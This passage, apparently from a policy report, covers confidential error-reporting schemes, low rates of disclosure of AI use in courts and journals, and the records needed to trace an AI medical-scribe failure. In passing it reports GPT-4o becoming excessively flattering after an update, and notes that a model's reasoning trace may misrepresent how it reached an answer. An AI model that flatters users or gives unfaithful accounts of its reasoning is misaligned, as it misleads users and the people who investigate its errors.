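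The pilot's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The pilot may need the stamped strip later. Under the policy in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't use the report itself to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, however, if all of these conditions hold:

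- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have. The strip proves this.

Reports about crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA leaves the names on them and sends crime reports to the Justice Department, accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and both to the FAA. The system therefore mostly protects people who report near misses and minor violations.

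Under a similar rule for lawyers, Schwartz might have avoided a fine if he had discovered the invented cases and reported them within ten days of filing the brief. The rule would probably not have covered his later silence about *Varghese*, which was no longer an inadvertent mistake.

NASA's method limits investigators because the agency can't question the pilot again once it has returned the strip and destroyed the original report. Someone studying an AI failure would want to compare the report with the prompts and the original draft, and would have to ask for them in the first few days.

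NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The average for 2025 was 11,000 a month, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). In February 2026 NASA received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. These totals can't be used to measure how often something goes wrong, because the people who choose to report are not a representative sample and, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns, NASA doesn't verify the reports.

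### Protected analysis in hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals, doctors and other health-care providers a privilege covering their analysis of what went wrong, but it doesn't waive anyone's penalty. A provider prepares information about an error and sends it to a patient safety organization, a body that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed for this purpose. The organization studies reports from many providers and sends back advice.

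The Act calls the protected material "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code defines this to include reports, analyses and spoken statements that a provider prepares for a patient safety organization and reports to it, if they could improve care. It also includes the organization's own analyses and the provider's deliberations within its reporting system.

A patient who sues can't obtain this material through discovery or use it as evidence, and neither can a state licensing board that wants to discipline the doctor. The U.S. Code sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure of material that identifies a provider, patient or reporter. Employers may not dismiss staff for reporting in good faith. The privilege has exceptions. A judge in a criminal case can release the material after reviewing it privately, if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case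 and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The material can also be disclosed if every provider it identifies agrees.

The patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, and other original records are never protected. Congress wanted to encourage new analysis without taking away evidence that patients could already get. HHS's guidance on the Act, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), quotes Senator Jim Jeffords, who introduced the bill, as saying that it "neither strengthens nor weakens the existing system of tort and liability law".

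Whether the Act protects other documents depends largely on why someone wrote them. It could protect a nurse's account of an error if she wrote it for a patient safety organization, but not if she wrote it for the hospital's liability staff. In either case, a lawyer can question her about what she saw.

### Full recordings with restricted use

A cockpit voice recorder captures what pilots say and other sounds in the cockpit. For years, US rules required it to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. The recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation before the airline's officials learned how serious the event was. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, at an extra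 cost of no more than about $5,200 per recorder.

Pilot unions objected to the 25-hour recorders on privacy grounds, according to Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft*. But the law already restricts how people can use the recordings. U.S. Code's *49 USC 1114* bars the NTSB from releasing them to the public, although the agency publishes transcripts. Under the U.S. Code, someone suing over a crash can obtain a recording only if a judge reviews it privately and decides that the available transcripts don't provide enough information for that person to get a fair trial. The judge must then limit the recording to people who need it for the case, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. No part of the NTSB's accident report can be evidence in a suit for damages over the accident.

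Judges sometimes allow cockpit voice recordings in court. U.S. prosecutors asked in *Government's Motion for Protective Order Regarding Cockpit Voice Recorders* to play Flight 93's recording at a trial over the September 11 attacks, and the judge let the jury hear it.

A similar rule would suit the audio from AI scribes. A hospital could keep the recording of a consultation for years and give the transcript to a patient who sued. It would hand over the audio only if a judge decided that the transcript wasn't enough. The transcript usually wouldn't be enough if the patient said the software had invented a sentence.

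A rule that restricted only the regulator would do less for a junior doctor who worries that managers will read her prompts. The FAA can't use cockpit recordings to impose penalties, but it doesn't control what an aircraft's owner or insurer does with a recording after investigators return it, according to NBAA, a trade association for business aviation. A hospital already holds its own AI logs, so protecting the doctor would require a rule that restricted the hospital too.

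Restrictions can also fail by accident. While trying to identify a ringing noise in the cockpit recording from UPS Flight 2976, which crashed in Louisville in 2025, the NTSB published images of the sound's frequencies. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that a man who said he knew nothing about audio used AI tools to turn the images back into sound in about ten minutes. Others posted their versions online, and the NTSB temporarily took down the public files for all its investigations. Removing names from a report about an AI failure might be similarly weak protection, particularly if the report quotes the prompts.

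### What injured people can find out

The main objection to confidentiality is that it can keep injured people from learning what went wrong. A hospital might discover that its AI scribe had been leaving allergies out of notes for months and record this only in a protected analysis. An injured patient would then have to sue using a chart with no sign of the problem.

Defenders reply that the original records stay open and only the safety analysis is closed. The Act doesn't stop anyone from repeating an analysis, so the patient's own expert can study those records and may reach the same conclusion as the hospital. That is a reasonable answer, but the patient has to pay for work the hospital has already done, and the expert will usually see only one patient's records.

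HHS wrote in 2016 that some providers appeared to be keeping legally required records only in their protected systems. Others seemed to be putting a copy there, destroying the original and refusing to release the copy. HHS said that a required record is unprotected no matter where the provider keeps it, and that a copy loses its protection if the original no longer exists.

Courts have disagreed about which records are protected. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records "relating to any adverse medical incident" (quoted in Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Tallahassee Memorial v Wiles*). The Florida Supreme Court relied on that right, and on state record-keeping rules, to hold that the federal Act did not protect records that Florida required hospitals to create. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) argued in its petition to the US Supreme Court that a state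 cannot override Congress's definition. Doctors worried that losing the protection "could stifle the sharing of information" (American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case*).

A federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. Tara Loux, a doctor suing her former employers for discrimination, wanted their quality files and referral logs. The trial judge ordered the employers to produce them because they hadn't shown that the files existed for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organization. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Act contains no such test. The trial judge then reviewed the files privately and ruled that the hospital could withhold them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024). HHS's guidance had said documents could be protected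 if the provider prepared them "solely" for reporting, so this decision makes it easier for hospitals to keep documents confidential.

### Sorting the documents from one error

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin. An AI scribe drafts a note that lists no allergies, and the doctor signs it after 20 seconds. A week later, a colleague relying on the note prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care. The table sorts the clinic's documents under the Act and HHS's guidance. "Open" means that the Act doesn't protect the document, though another privilege might.

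| Document | Track | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note and prescription | Open | Part of the medical record |
| Consultation audio, transcript and AI's original draft, if the clinic keeps them | Open | They existed before anyone prepared a safety report |
| Log showing the 20-second review | Open | The software made it during ordinary work |
| Incident form required by the state | Open | Written to meet a legal duty |
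| Copy of that form in the clinic's safety reporting system | Protected | But only while the clinic keeps the original elsewhere |
| Doctor's account for the clinic's liability staff | Open | Written for another purpose |
| Doctor's account for the patient safety organization | Protected | Written for reporting |
| List of other patients whose drafts omitted an allergy, compiled for the organization | Protected | New analysis, though each patient's chart stays open |
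| Analysis of why the scribe failed and the doctor missed it | Protected | Safety analysis |

The open documents would give this patient a strong case. They show that she mentioned the allergy, that the software left it out and that the doctor barely looked at the draft. But she could not get the list of other patients, which might be her best evidence against the scribe's supplier.

Her case would be much weaker if the clinic had followed a policy of deleting audio, transcripts and drafts after a week. The open track would then contain a note with no allergy in it and a log of a quick signature, and nothing would show whether she had mentioned penicillin. The only surviving copy of the draft might be in the clinic's safety reporting system. Under HHS's guidance, that copy is clearly unprotected only if a rule required the clinic to keep the original. The patient could point out that, under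 the Act, reporting a copy of a separate record doesn't by itself protect the copy, but she would need to know that it existed. The two-track arrangement therefore works well for AI errors only if the clinic has to keep the AI's output.

### Where people can report AI errors

A hospital can already report this kind of error confidentially, because the Patient Safety Act defines protected material by its purpose and doesn't exclude errors involving software. If ten hospitals reported errors by the same AI scribe to a patient safety organization, and their reports named the product and its version, the organization could notice a fault that each hospital had blamed on a careless doctor. The Act also lets the organization share findings that don't identify anyone, so it could warn the supplier.

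Lawyers and brokers can't use the Act, because it covers only health-care providers. NASA lists medicine, railways, law enforcement and cybersecurity among the fields that have adopted its model, but not legal practice or finance. That list may be incomplete, so a smaller scheme could exist in either field. Public AI incident databases accept cases from any profession, but they can't waive a penalty or create a privilege.

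A scheme for lawyers would be harder to set up than NASA's. The FAA could promise to waive penalties because it imposed them. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing may face sanctions from a judge, discipline from a licensing body and a lawsuit from the client. A promise from one of them wouldn't bind the others, so reporting would still be risky for the lawyer.

### Evidence that protection increases reporting

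People who run these schemes are confident that protection works. ACSF (2026), which runs a reporting programme for business aviation, says crews disclose more, including their own errors, because their reports don't lead to enforcement. That is plausible, but ACSF offers no comparison with crews who lacked the protection.

NASA's intake rose from about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but over those decades air travel grew, reporting moved online and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes. Annual intake also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the number of reports depends heavily on how much people fly.

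The number of reports can also fall under protected schemes. A US Air Force programme was on course for 543 reports in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 688 the year before, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). ACSF's reports also fell during 2025, and it couldn't tell whether flying had become safer or employees had stopped taking part.

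Even the crash of TWA Flight 514 is better evidence for sharing reports than for protecting the people who make them, because the United crew had already reported their mistake.

Florida might offer a better test. If hospitals report less when they fear that patients will see their analysis, reports from Florida should have fallen after its Supreme Court narrowed the protection, compared with reports from states where the law didn't change. Patient safety organizations could check this from their own records.

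## Do professionals disclose their AI use when told to?

Almost nobody has followed the disclosure rule at Canada's Federal Court, which began requiring declarations of AI use in December 2023. By early November 2024 it had received two, one in English and one in French, according to Schmitz (2024) in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Chief Justice Crampton put the number for all of 2024 at "three or four". The CBA's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) put the total at still only four or five "at last check" in May 2025, which seems to be the latest public count. The court did not take part in the 2026 survey of Canadian courts in *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* (Mach, 2026).

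It is less clear how many filings should have carried a declaration. Crampton relied on shows of hands at conferences, and the minutes mention an immigration meeting where over half of the attendees said they used AI. Some of those lawyers may have used it only for emails. This uncertainty hardly matters, though, because there are so few declarations. If AI had generated content in just 1% of the 2024 filings, or about 280, four declarations would mean that one in 70 complied.

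Crampton gave CBA National three possible explanations: lawyers weren't using AI to draft their filings, didn't know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first is hard to believe, because Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, said that of the 24,000 cases expected that year, "we know that more than two" had involved AI. It is difficult to choose between the other two without knowing which filings contain AI text. There is better evidence from academic publishing, where researchers have measured both disclosure and signs of AI use.

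### How often researchers disclose

He and Bu (2025) collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals for *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. About 70% had one, and nearly all of those required disclosure. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help write them. A keyword search picked out likely passages, and a language model judged whether each was a disclosure. They found disclosures in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

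These figures are probably too low for journals as a whole, because He and Bu could use only papers they could download, which came disproportionately from open-access publishers. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) took a random sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals, weighted it to match the whole literature, and found disclosures in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Of the 98 disclosing articles from 2025, 79 came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript. Elsevier's rate was 7.0%, Wiley's was 1.4%, and the American Chemical Society's was zero. Authors seem much more likely to disclose when a publisher gives them a place to do it.

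Medical journals that ask about AI during submission get similar rates. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted disclosures in 1,431 (5.7%) of the 25,114 manuscripts submitted to the group's 49 journals by that November. Most authors who disclosed AI use (87%) had used it to improve their writing. In surveys the paper cites for comparison, 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. Those surveys asked about research in general, though, and someone can use AI every week and still write a particular paper without it.

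The JAMA Network requires every author to answer a question about AI use. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared using it for 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period. It later reached as much as 6%, according to the team's reply to a reader, *Author AI Disclosure*.

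Disclosure is far more common in some parts of computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI disclosure statements in 40% of papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In some of these statements, authors said they had not used AI, so the share admitting to it may be a little lower. Computer scientists may also find AI use less embarrassing than other researchers do. Even so, these rates are strong evidence against the idea that professionals won't disclose their AI use.

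### What detectors add

He and Bu estimated actual AI use from word frequencies. Suppose, for example, that "pivotal" appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of those written by AI. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, AI probably wrote about a fifth of them, because that mixture would produce 3%. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives at once, looking for the mixture that best fitted the counts. The method estimates the share of AI use in a large group of papers, but can't identify which papers used AI or distinguish light polishing from wholesale drafting.

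He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it, which implies AI use in roughly 17% of papers. If Cokyasar's disclosure rate of 3.7% applied to those papers, the ratio would be nearer five to one. The comparison is rough because Cokyasar studied only engineering and covered all of 2025, but it shows that the 40-to-one figure depends heavily on which papers He and Bu could download.

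He and Bu also found that AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported this as a finding about disclosure rates, but He and Bu had compared the growth of AI use. A policy that allows AI and asks authors to disclose it gives them little reason to use it less. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with a policy, close to the 70% of journals that have one, so the policies may have made little difference to disclosure. A proper test would compare the share of papers disclosing AI use in each group and leave out papers published before their journal adopted its policy, but He and Bu didn't have the adoption dates.

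Other detectors score each text separately. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, covers ten journals published by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which used one of these detectors, made by Pangram Labs. Evanko and Di Natale first checked it on manuscripts submitted before ChatGPT's release, when almost any detection would be a false alarm. It flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%), compared with 23% in 2024.

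The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts submitted to the AACR, but only 9% of all submissions included a disclosure. At most a quarter of the flagged manuscripts could therefore have included one. The true share is probably lower, because some authors will have disclosed AI use that left no trace in the abstract. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that put the figure at "less than 25%".

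False alarms can't explain a gap that large. At the earlier false-alarm rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 16 of the 7,177 manuscripts, but it flagged about 2,600. The rate could have risen since, perhaps because people have begun to imitate the style of AI text, but it would have to be many times higher to close the gap. A bigger problem is that the detector doesn't distinguish between passages that AI wrote, translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have their text flagged. Much of the undisclosed use may therefore be help with English.

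Detector errors matter much more in a study of *JAMA Network Open*. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues ran a different detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025. They counted an article as flagged if, according to the detector, AI had more likely than not written over 10% of the text. The detector flagged 195 articles, including 11.3% of those published in March 2025. Only 15 articles acknowledged using AI for the writing, and the detector flagged just six of them.

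Taken at face value, authors disclosed AI use in six of the 195 flagged articles, or 3%. But before ChatGPT's release the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, so some of the 195 are probably false alarms. It also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors said they had used AI, perhaps because AI had written less than a tenth of the text. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions:

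- If 1% of all the articles were false alarms, about 122 of the flagged articles really used AI. If the detector catches only 40% of AI-assisted articles (six out of 15), there were about 305 altogether, and 5% of them disclosed it.
- If 2.2% were false alarms, there were only about 90 AI-assisted articles, and 17% disclosed it.

The 40% comes from 15 articles, so neither answer is precise. But most authors who used AI failed to disclose it under either assumption.

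| Where | Share disclosing AI use | Closest evidence of actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Federal Court filings, 2024 | About 0.01% | Over half of lawyers at some events say they use AI |
| Papers in leading journals, early 2025 | 0.43% | About 17%, from word frequencies |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | No estimate of the share |
| JAMA Network submissions, May 2025 | 4.2% | 11.3% of *JAMA Network Open* articles flagged, March 2025 |
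| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | 50% to 76% of researchers in surveys |
| AACR submissions, first half of 2025 | 9% | 36% of abstracts flagged |
| EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026 papers | 40% and 64% | No estimate of the share |

The AACR and JAMA rows suggest that perhaps a quarter to a third of authors who use AI disclose it when a publisher requires an answer at submission. This estimate is optimistic because detectors miss some AI use and the JAMA row compares submitted manuscripts with published articles, but it is still much higher than one in 40.

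### Why people don't disclose

Many of the lawyers who don't declare their AI use at the Federal Court may not know the rule, since they have to learn about the notice and remember to add a declaration. The court posted videos explaining the rule in November 2024, and the English one had a little over 400 views after three days. Not knowing the rule explains much less at the JAMA Network, where everyone who submits a manuscript is asked about AI use. However, the person who fills in the form might not know whether their co-authors used AI, and manuscripts in the BMJ count had almost nine authors on average.

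Unclear rules about what to disclose are a better explanation for the journals. In his video, Diner said that a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case exists. The lawyer might reasonably have thought otherwise, since the filing need not include any of the chatbot's sentences. Diner's test was to ask, "Is AI doing something that I would have previously done myself?" Taken literally, that would cover proofreading, which he said lawyers need not declare. Six months later, according to the CBA minutes, the intellectual property lawyers' representative was still asking when the court required a declaration.

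Researchers also disagree about when AI use needs to be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The average was 2.95, with wide variation between people. Respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary when AI had proposed a hypothesis, but rarely when it had made a paper more readable. Improving the language is also the most common use that authors declare to BMJ and JAMA journals. If many other authors used AI the same way and decided that they didn't need to disclose it, that alone could produce a large gap between use and disclosure. In their reply, the JAMA team lean towards this explanation, suggesting that authors have "differing views" about what they should disclose.

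He and Bu also suspect that stigma discourages disclosure, because authors worry that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. Experiments have found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. The AACR's journals rejected flagged manuscripts more often before peer review, but those manuscripts may have been weaker, and the difference doesn't show whether disclosing would have hurt them. In May 2024 the Federal Court promised not to hold declarations against anyone, but it still had only two by November. That promise may not reassure a lawyer who worries more about what the client or the other side will think.

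Bu and He had described authors as taking a "cautious approach" to disclosure. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. But he also blamed publishers for exempting "light editing" without defining its limits, which makes it harder to know who is lying.

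The AACR's peer reviewers provide better evidence of concealment than its authors do. The association banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023. Detections of AI text in their comments fell that quarter and then began rising again. In 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviewers' comments, and its false-alarm rate was 0.03%. Some reviewers may have missed the announcement, but those who knew about the ban had an obvious reason not to disclose their AI use.

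A publisher could run an experiment to test whether authors fail to disclose AI use because they misunderstand what counts or because they are hiding it. It could ask a random half of its authors whether they used AI, and ask the other half to tick the tasks they used it for on a list that includes translation and grammar. If the list produced far more disclosures, the first group had probably misunderstood the question. If it made little difference, concealment would look more likely.

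### Error rates based on disclosed cases

People who disclose their AI use may not be typical of everyone using AI, which would make low disclosure a bigger problem. A lawyer who checks every citation has less to fear from a declaration, and may also be more conscientious about court rules.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI. Careful lawyers write 400, and 1% of those contain a false citation. Hurried lawyers write 600, and 10% of those contain one. The careful lawyers disclose AI use in half their briefs, and the hurried lawyers disclose it in 5%.

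| Invented example | Careful lawyers | Hurried lawyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs written with AI | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Of these, briefs with a false citation | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Briefs that disclose AI use | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| Of these, briefs with a false citation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A court that looked only at the disclosed briefs would find false citations in five out of 230, or 2.2%. The true rate for AI-assisted briefs is 6.4%, almost three times as high. The court's estimate is too low because careful lawyers wrote 87% of the disclosed briefs but only 40% of all AI-assisted briefs. This happens even though no lawyer has lied about an error and each group's disclosed briefs are just as accurate as its undisclosed ones.

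Undisclosed AI use can reverse the comparison with ordinary briefs. Suppose lawyers also file 4,000 briefs written without AI, and 2% of those (80) contain a false citation. The court can't distinguish these from the 770 undisclosed AI briefs, 59 of which contain a false citation. The error rate among all briefs with no declaration is then 139 out of 4,770, or 2.9%. The court would conclude that briefs written with AI are safer than the rest, when they are three times as likely to contain a false citation as briefs written without it.

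Better compliance could then look like a sharp rise in errors. If the hurried lawyers also started disclosing half the time, the court would find 32 false citations in 500 disclosed briefs. Its measured error rate would rise from 2.2% to 6.4%, although nobody's work had got worse.

Courts can also overestimate the error rate, because they often discover undisclosed AI use through the errors themselves. The Federal Court caught the lawyer it fined $100 that way. If the court in the example found all 59 undisclosed briefs with errors and added them to the 230 disclosed ones, it would calculate an error rate of 22%.

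A court could avoid both mistakes by checking the citations in a random sample of filings, whether or not they carry a declaration. That would give a sound overall error rate. To find the rate for AI-assisted filings alone, the court would also need to know which filings in the sample involved AI, without relying on lawyers to disclose it. Software logs could provide that information for the tools that keep them.

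### Lawyers and clinicians

Lawyers are probably like the authors in the research in that few will declare AI use when a rule leaves them to volunteer it. The Federal Court's rate is lower than any of the journals' recent rates. But the size of the gap in journals is a poor guide to the gap in court filings. A lawyer's declaration goes to an opponent who is paid to find mistakes, which gives the lawyer a stronger reason to stay silent than most authors have. However, a lawyer who gives a court a false answer risks sanctions, so the two New York judges who require a certification with every submission might get more honest answers than the JAMA Network does. Their files would be a good place to check whether they do.

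Researchers could also measure the gap in court filings directly. They could run a detector on filings from before November 2022 to find its false-alarm rate, as Evanko and Di Natale did with manuscripts, and then run it on recent filings. They would need to measure that rate anew for legal text, because lawyers reuse standard paragraphs and quote statutes at length, and a detector that works on cancer research might handle such text badly.

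The findings carry over less well to clinicians. Many of the people submitting to medical journals presumably treat patients, but the studies covered them as authors. A clinic's software can automatically add a disclaimer to every AI-drafted message, and the disclosure rate then depends more on the software's settings than on anyone's honesty. A routine requirement can produce thousands of disclosures, as it did on Palm Beach County's police reports. But in California, a count of disclaimers wouldn't show how many clinics comply, because messages that a provider has reviewed are exempt. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient on a personal phone is in much the same position as an author or a lawyer, because nobody will know unless the doctor mentions it.

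## What records are needed to reconstruct a failure?

If every professional disclosed their AI use, investigators would know which failures might involve AI. They would still have to reconstruct each one, which means working out from records what happened, in what order and why.

Suppose a doctor wants a patient with diabetes to take 15 milligrams of prednisone, a steroid, every day. An AI scribe transcribes the consultation, fetches the patient's medication list and drafts a note. The doctor signs the note, and the clinic's software copies the dose into a prescription. But the signed note says 50 milligrams, and three weeks later the patient is in hospital with dangerously high blood sugar. In this invented case, at least five explanations would fit:

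- Misheard audio: the doctor said "fifteen", and the speech recognition wrote "fifty".
- Model error: the transcript and the medication list both said 15, but the model that drafts the notes wrote 50.
- Bad retrieved data: the transcript was right, but the medication list was out of date and said 50, and the draft followed the list.
- Clinician's edit: the draft said 15, and the doctor changed it to 50 by mistake.
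- Unread draft: the draft said 50, and the doctor signed it without reading it.

The clinic needs to know which it was, because better speech recognition would do nothing about an outdated medication list.

### Three kinds of cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed a way to sort such explanations. They adapted it from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's error. They designed it for AI agents, but most of it also applies to a scribe.

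System factors come from how developers built the AI, so they stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training, its system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and its scaffolding (the ordinary software that passes information to and from the model). One system factor can cause failures for many users at once. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wasn't sure why, but suggested that several changes had combined badly, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

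Contextual factors vary from one use to the next. They include an unclear task, a tool that doesn't work and poor information, such as the outdated medication list.

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the AI handled a task. It may have overlooked something, misinterpreted it, chosen badly or carried out an action wrongly. Writing 50 when the figure in every source is 15 is one example. The term doesn't imply that software thinks as people do. Ezell and colleagues expect system or contextual factors to lie behind cognitive errors, so identifying the error doesn't fully explain the failure. For instance, the supplier might have changed the model the night before.

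Speech recognition errors are hard to classify. Speech recognition is part of the product, so its errors are a system factor, but a wrong transcript is also bad information for the model drafting the note. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise choosing whichever category points to a useful fix. That is sensible for one clinic, but two clinics could then label the same failure differently, which would make their totals hard to compare.

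The framework links these causes to three kinds of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table simplifies the paper's much longer list and applies it to the wrong-dose case.

| Kind of information | Examples | Causes it helps to identify | In the wrong-dose case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt; logs from the scaffolding | System | Whether the scribe had instructions to prefer the medication list |
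| Activity logs | User's prompts; outside information given to the model | Contextual | The transcript and the list |
| Activity logs | The model's reasoning, outputs and actions; times | All three | The original draft and when the model wrote it |
| System documentation | Technical documents; records of changes | System | Whether the supplier had just updated the scribe |
| System access | Model version and settings; a way to run the model | All three, mainly through reconstruction | Whether the same inputs produce 50 again |
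| Tool information | Tool's version, abilities, state and errors | Contextual | Whether the record system returned an old list |

None of this information is specific to cognitive errors. The most direct evidence of a cognitive error is often a reasoning trace, the text that some models produce while working towards an answer. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, says these traces have no equivalent in traditional software. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace may not match the process that produced the answer. If the scribe's trace mentioned "50 mg, per medication list", an investigator would have a good lead but should still check the list.

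Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include the exact model version and a redacted log, and that developers and deployers keep complete logs for investigators who request them. They suggest a default storage period that can be extended after an incident, and cite Anthropic's 30 days as an example. In the wrong-dose case, the patient reached hospital after three weeks, so a 30-day period would leave about nine days for someone to notice the error and request the logs.

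### What the doctor saw and did

The framework analyses the AI system, so it has no category for the doctor's edit or for her failure to read the draft. But a professional may introduce an error or fail to catch one. An investigator would also need to know what the professional saw and when, what they changed, and what they relied on.

A stored draft may not show what the doctor saw. Her screen might have shown only the first few lines of the medication section, or put a dose warning where she had to scroll to see it. The times when the draft appeared and when she edited and signed it would show whether she had a realistic chance to check the dose. The log would also have to identify who or what made each change, because templates and automatic corrections can alter text too.

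The information a clinician relied on is the hardest thing to record. Software can log that she opened the medication list before signing, but not that she remembered the dose from the patient's last visit. Only she can report that, and her memory of one consultation among hundreds will fade quickly, so someone should ask her early.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes why a model produced a response from why an organisation adopted it. The second question can be answered from records, without running the model again. In a software project, the records needed are the requirements, the state of the code, the changes, the tool interactions and the test results, all linked to the version that people accepted. In a clinic, the equivalent would be the transcript, medication list, draft, edits and sign-off, linked to the signed note.

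A single log could still mislead an investigator. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes the autonomy designers intend an AI agent to have from the autonomy it has in practice. The clinic's policy may say that a doctor reviews every draft, but if doctors usually sign within a few seconds, the scribe is in effect writing the record alone. To see this, the investigator would have to compare sign-off times across many notes, and might then blame one doctor less and the clinic's workload more.

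### Which record separates which explanations

Five explanations make ten pairs. The table gives the single record that would do most to separate each pair.

| | Model error | Bad retrieved data | Clinician's edit | Unread draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard audio | Transcript | Transcript | Original draft | Review log |
| Model error | | Medication list as fetched | Original draft | Review log |
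| Bad retrieved data | | | Original draft | Review log |
| Clinician's edit | | | | Original draft |

If the transcript says "fifty", the speech recognition is the likely culprit. If it says "fifteen", the error came later.

The review log records when the doctor opened and signed the draft. An unread draft explains why nobody caught the 50, but the 50 could still have come from misheard audio, a model error or bad retrieved data. An investigator who stopped after finding a four-second review would have identified a real cause but left the fault in the software.

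A sixth explanation is that the doctor said "fifty" by mistake. The transcript would read the same whether the doctor misspoke or was misheard, so only the recording can show which happened.

These pairs give a way to compare the kinds of record that courts, lawmakers and suppliers have argued over.

| Record | What it would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | AI helped to write the note | All five explanations |
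| Original draft, with the signed note | Whether the doctor introduced the 50 | If she didn't, where it came from and whether she read it |
| Full log, with the audio | Where the 50 first appeared and how long the draft was open | Whether she took in the dose; why the model wrote 50, if its sources said 15 |

A disclosure statement separates none of the ten pairs. The original draft, though short, separates four, and it would immediately show whether the doctor's edit introduced the error. It can't show whether the fault lay with the speech recognition, the model or the medication list, which may come from three different companies. California's police law requires agencies to keep the recording as well as the first draft. In the clinic, keeping both would also show whether the doctor misspoke, but telling the other three causes apart would require the transcript and the fetched list.

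### Evidence that disappears first

The full log in that table may not exist in one place. A model's inputs can come from the user, the scaffolding and the model's provider. This can make it difficult to reconstruct exactly what input an agent received, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The assembled input may also exist only temporarily.

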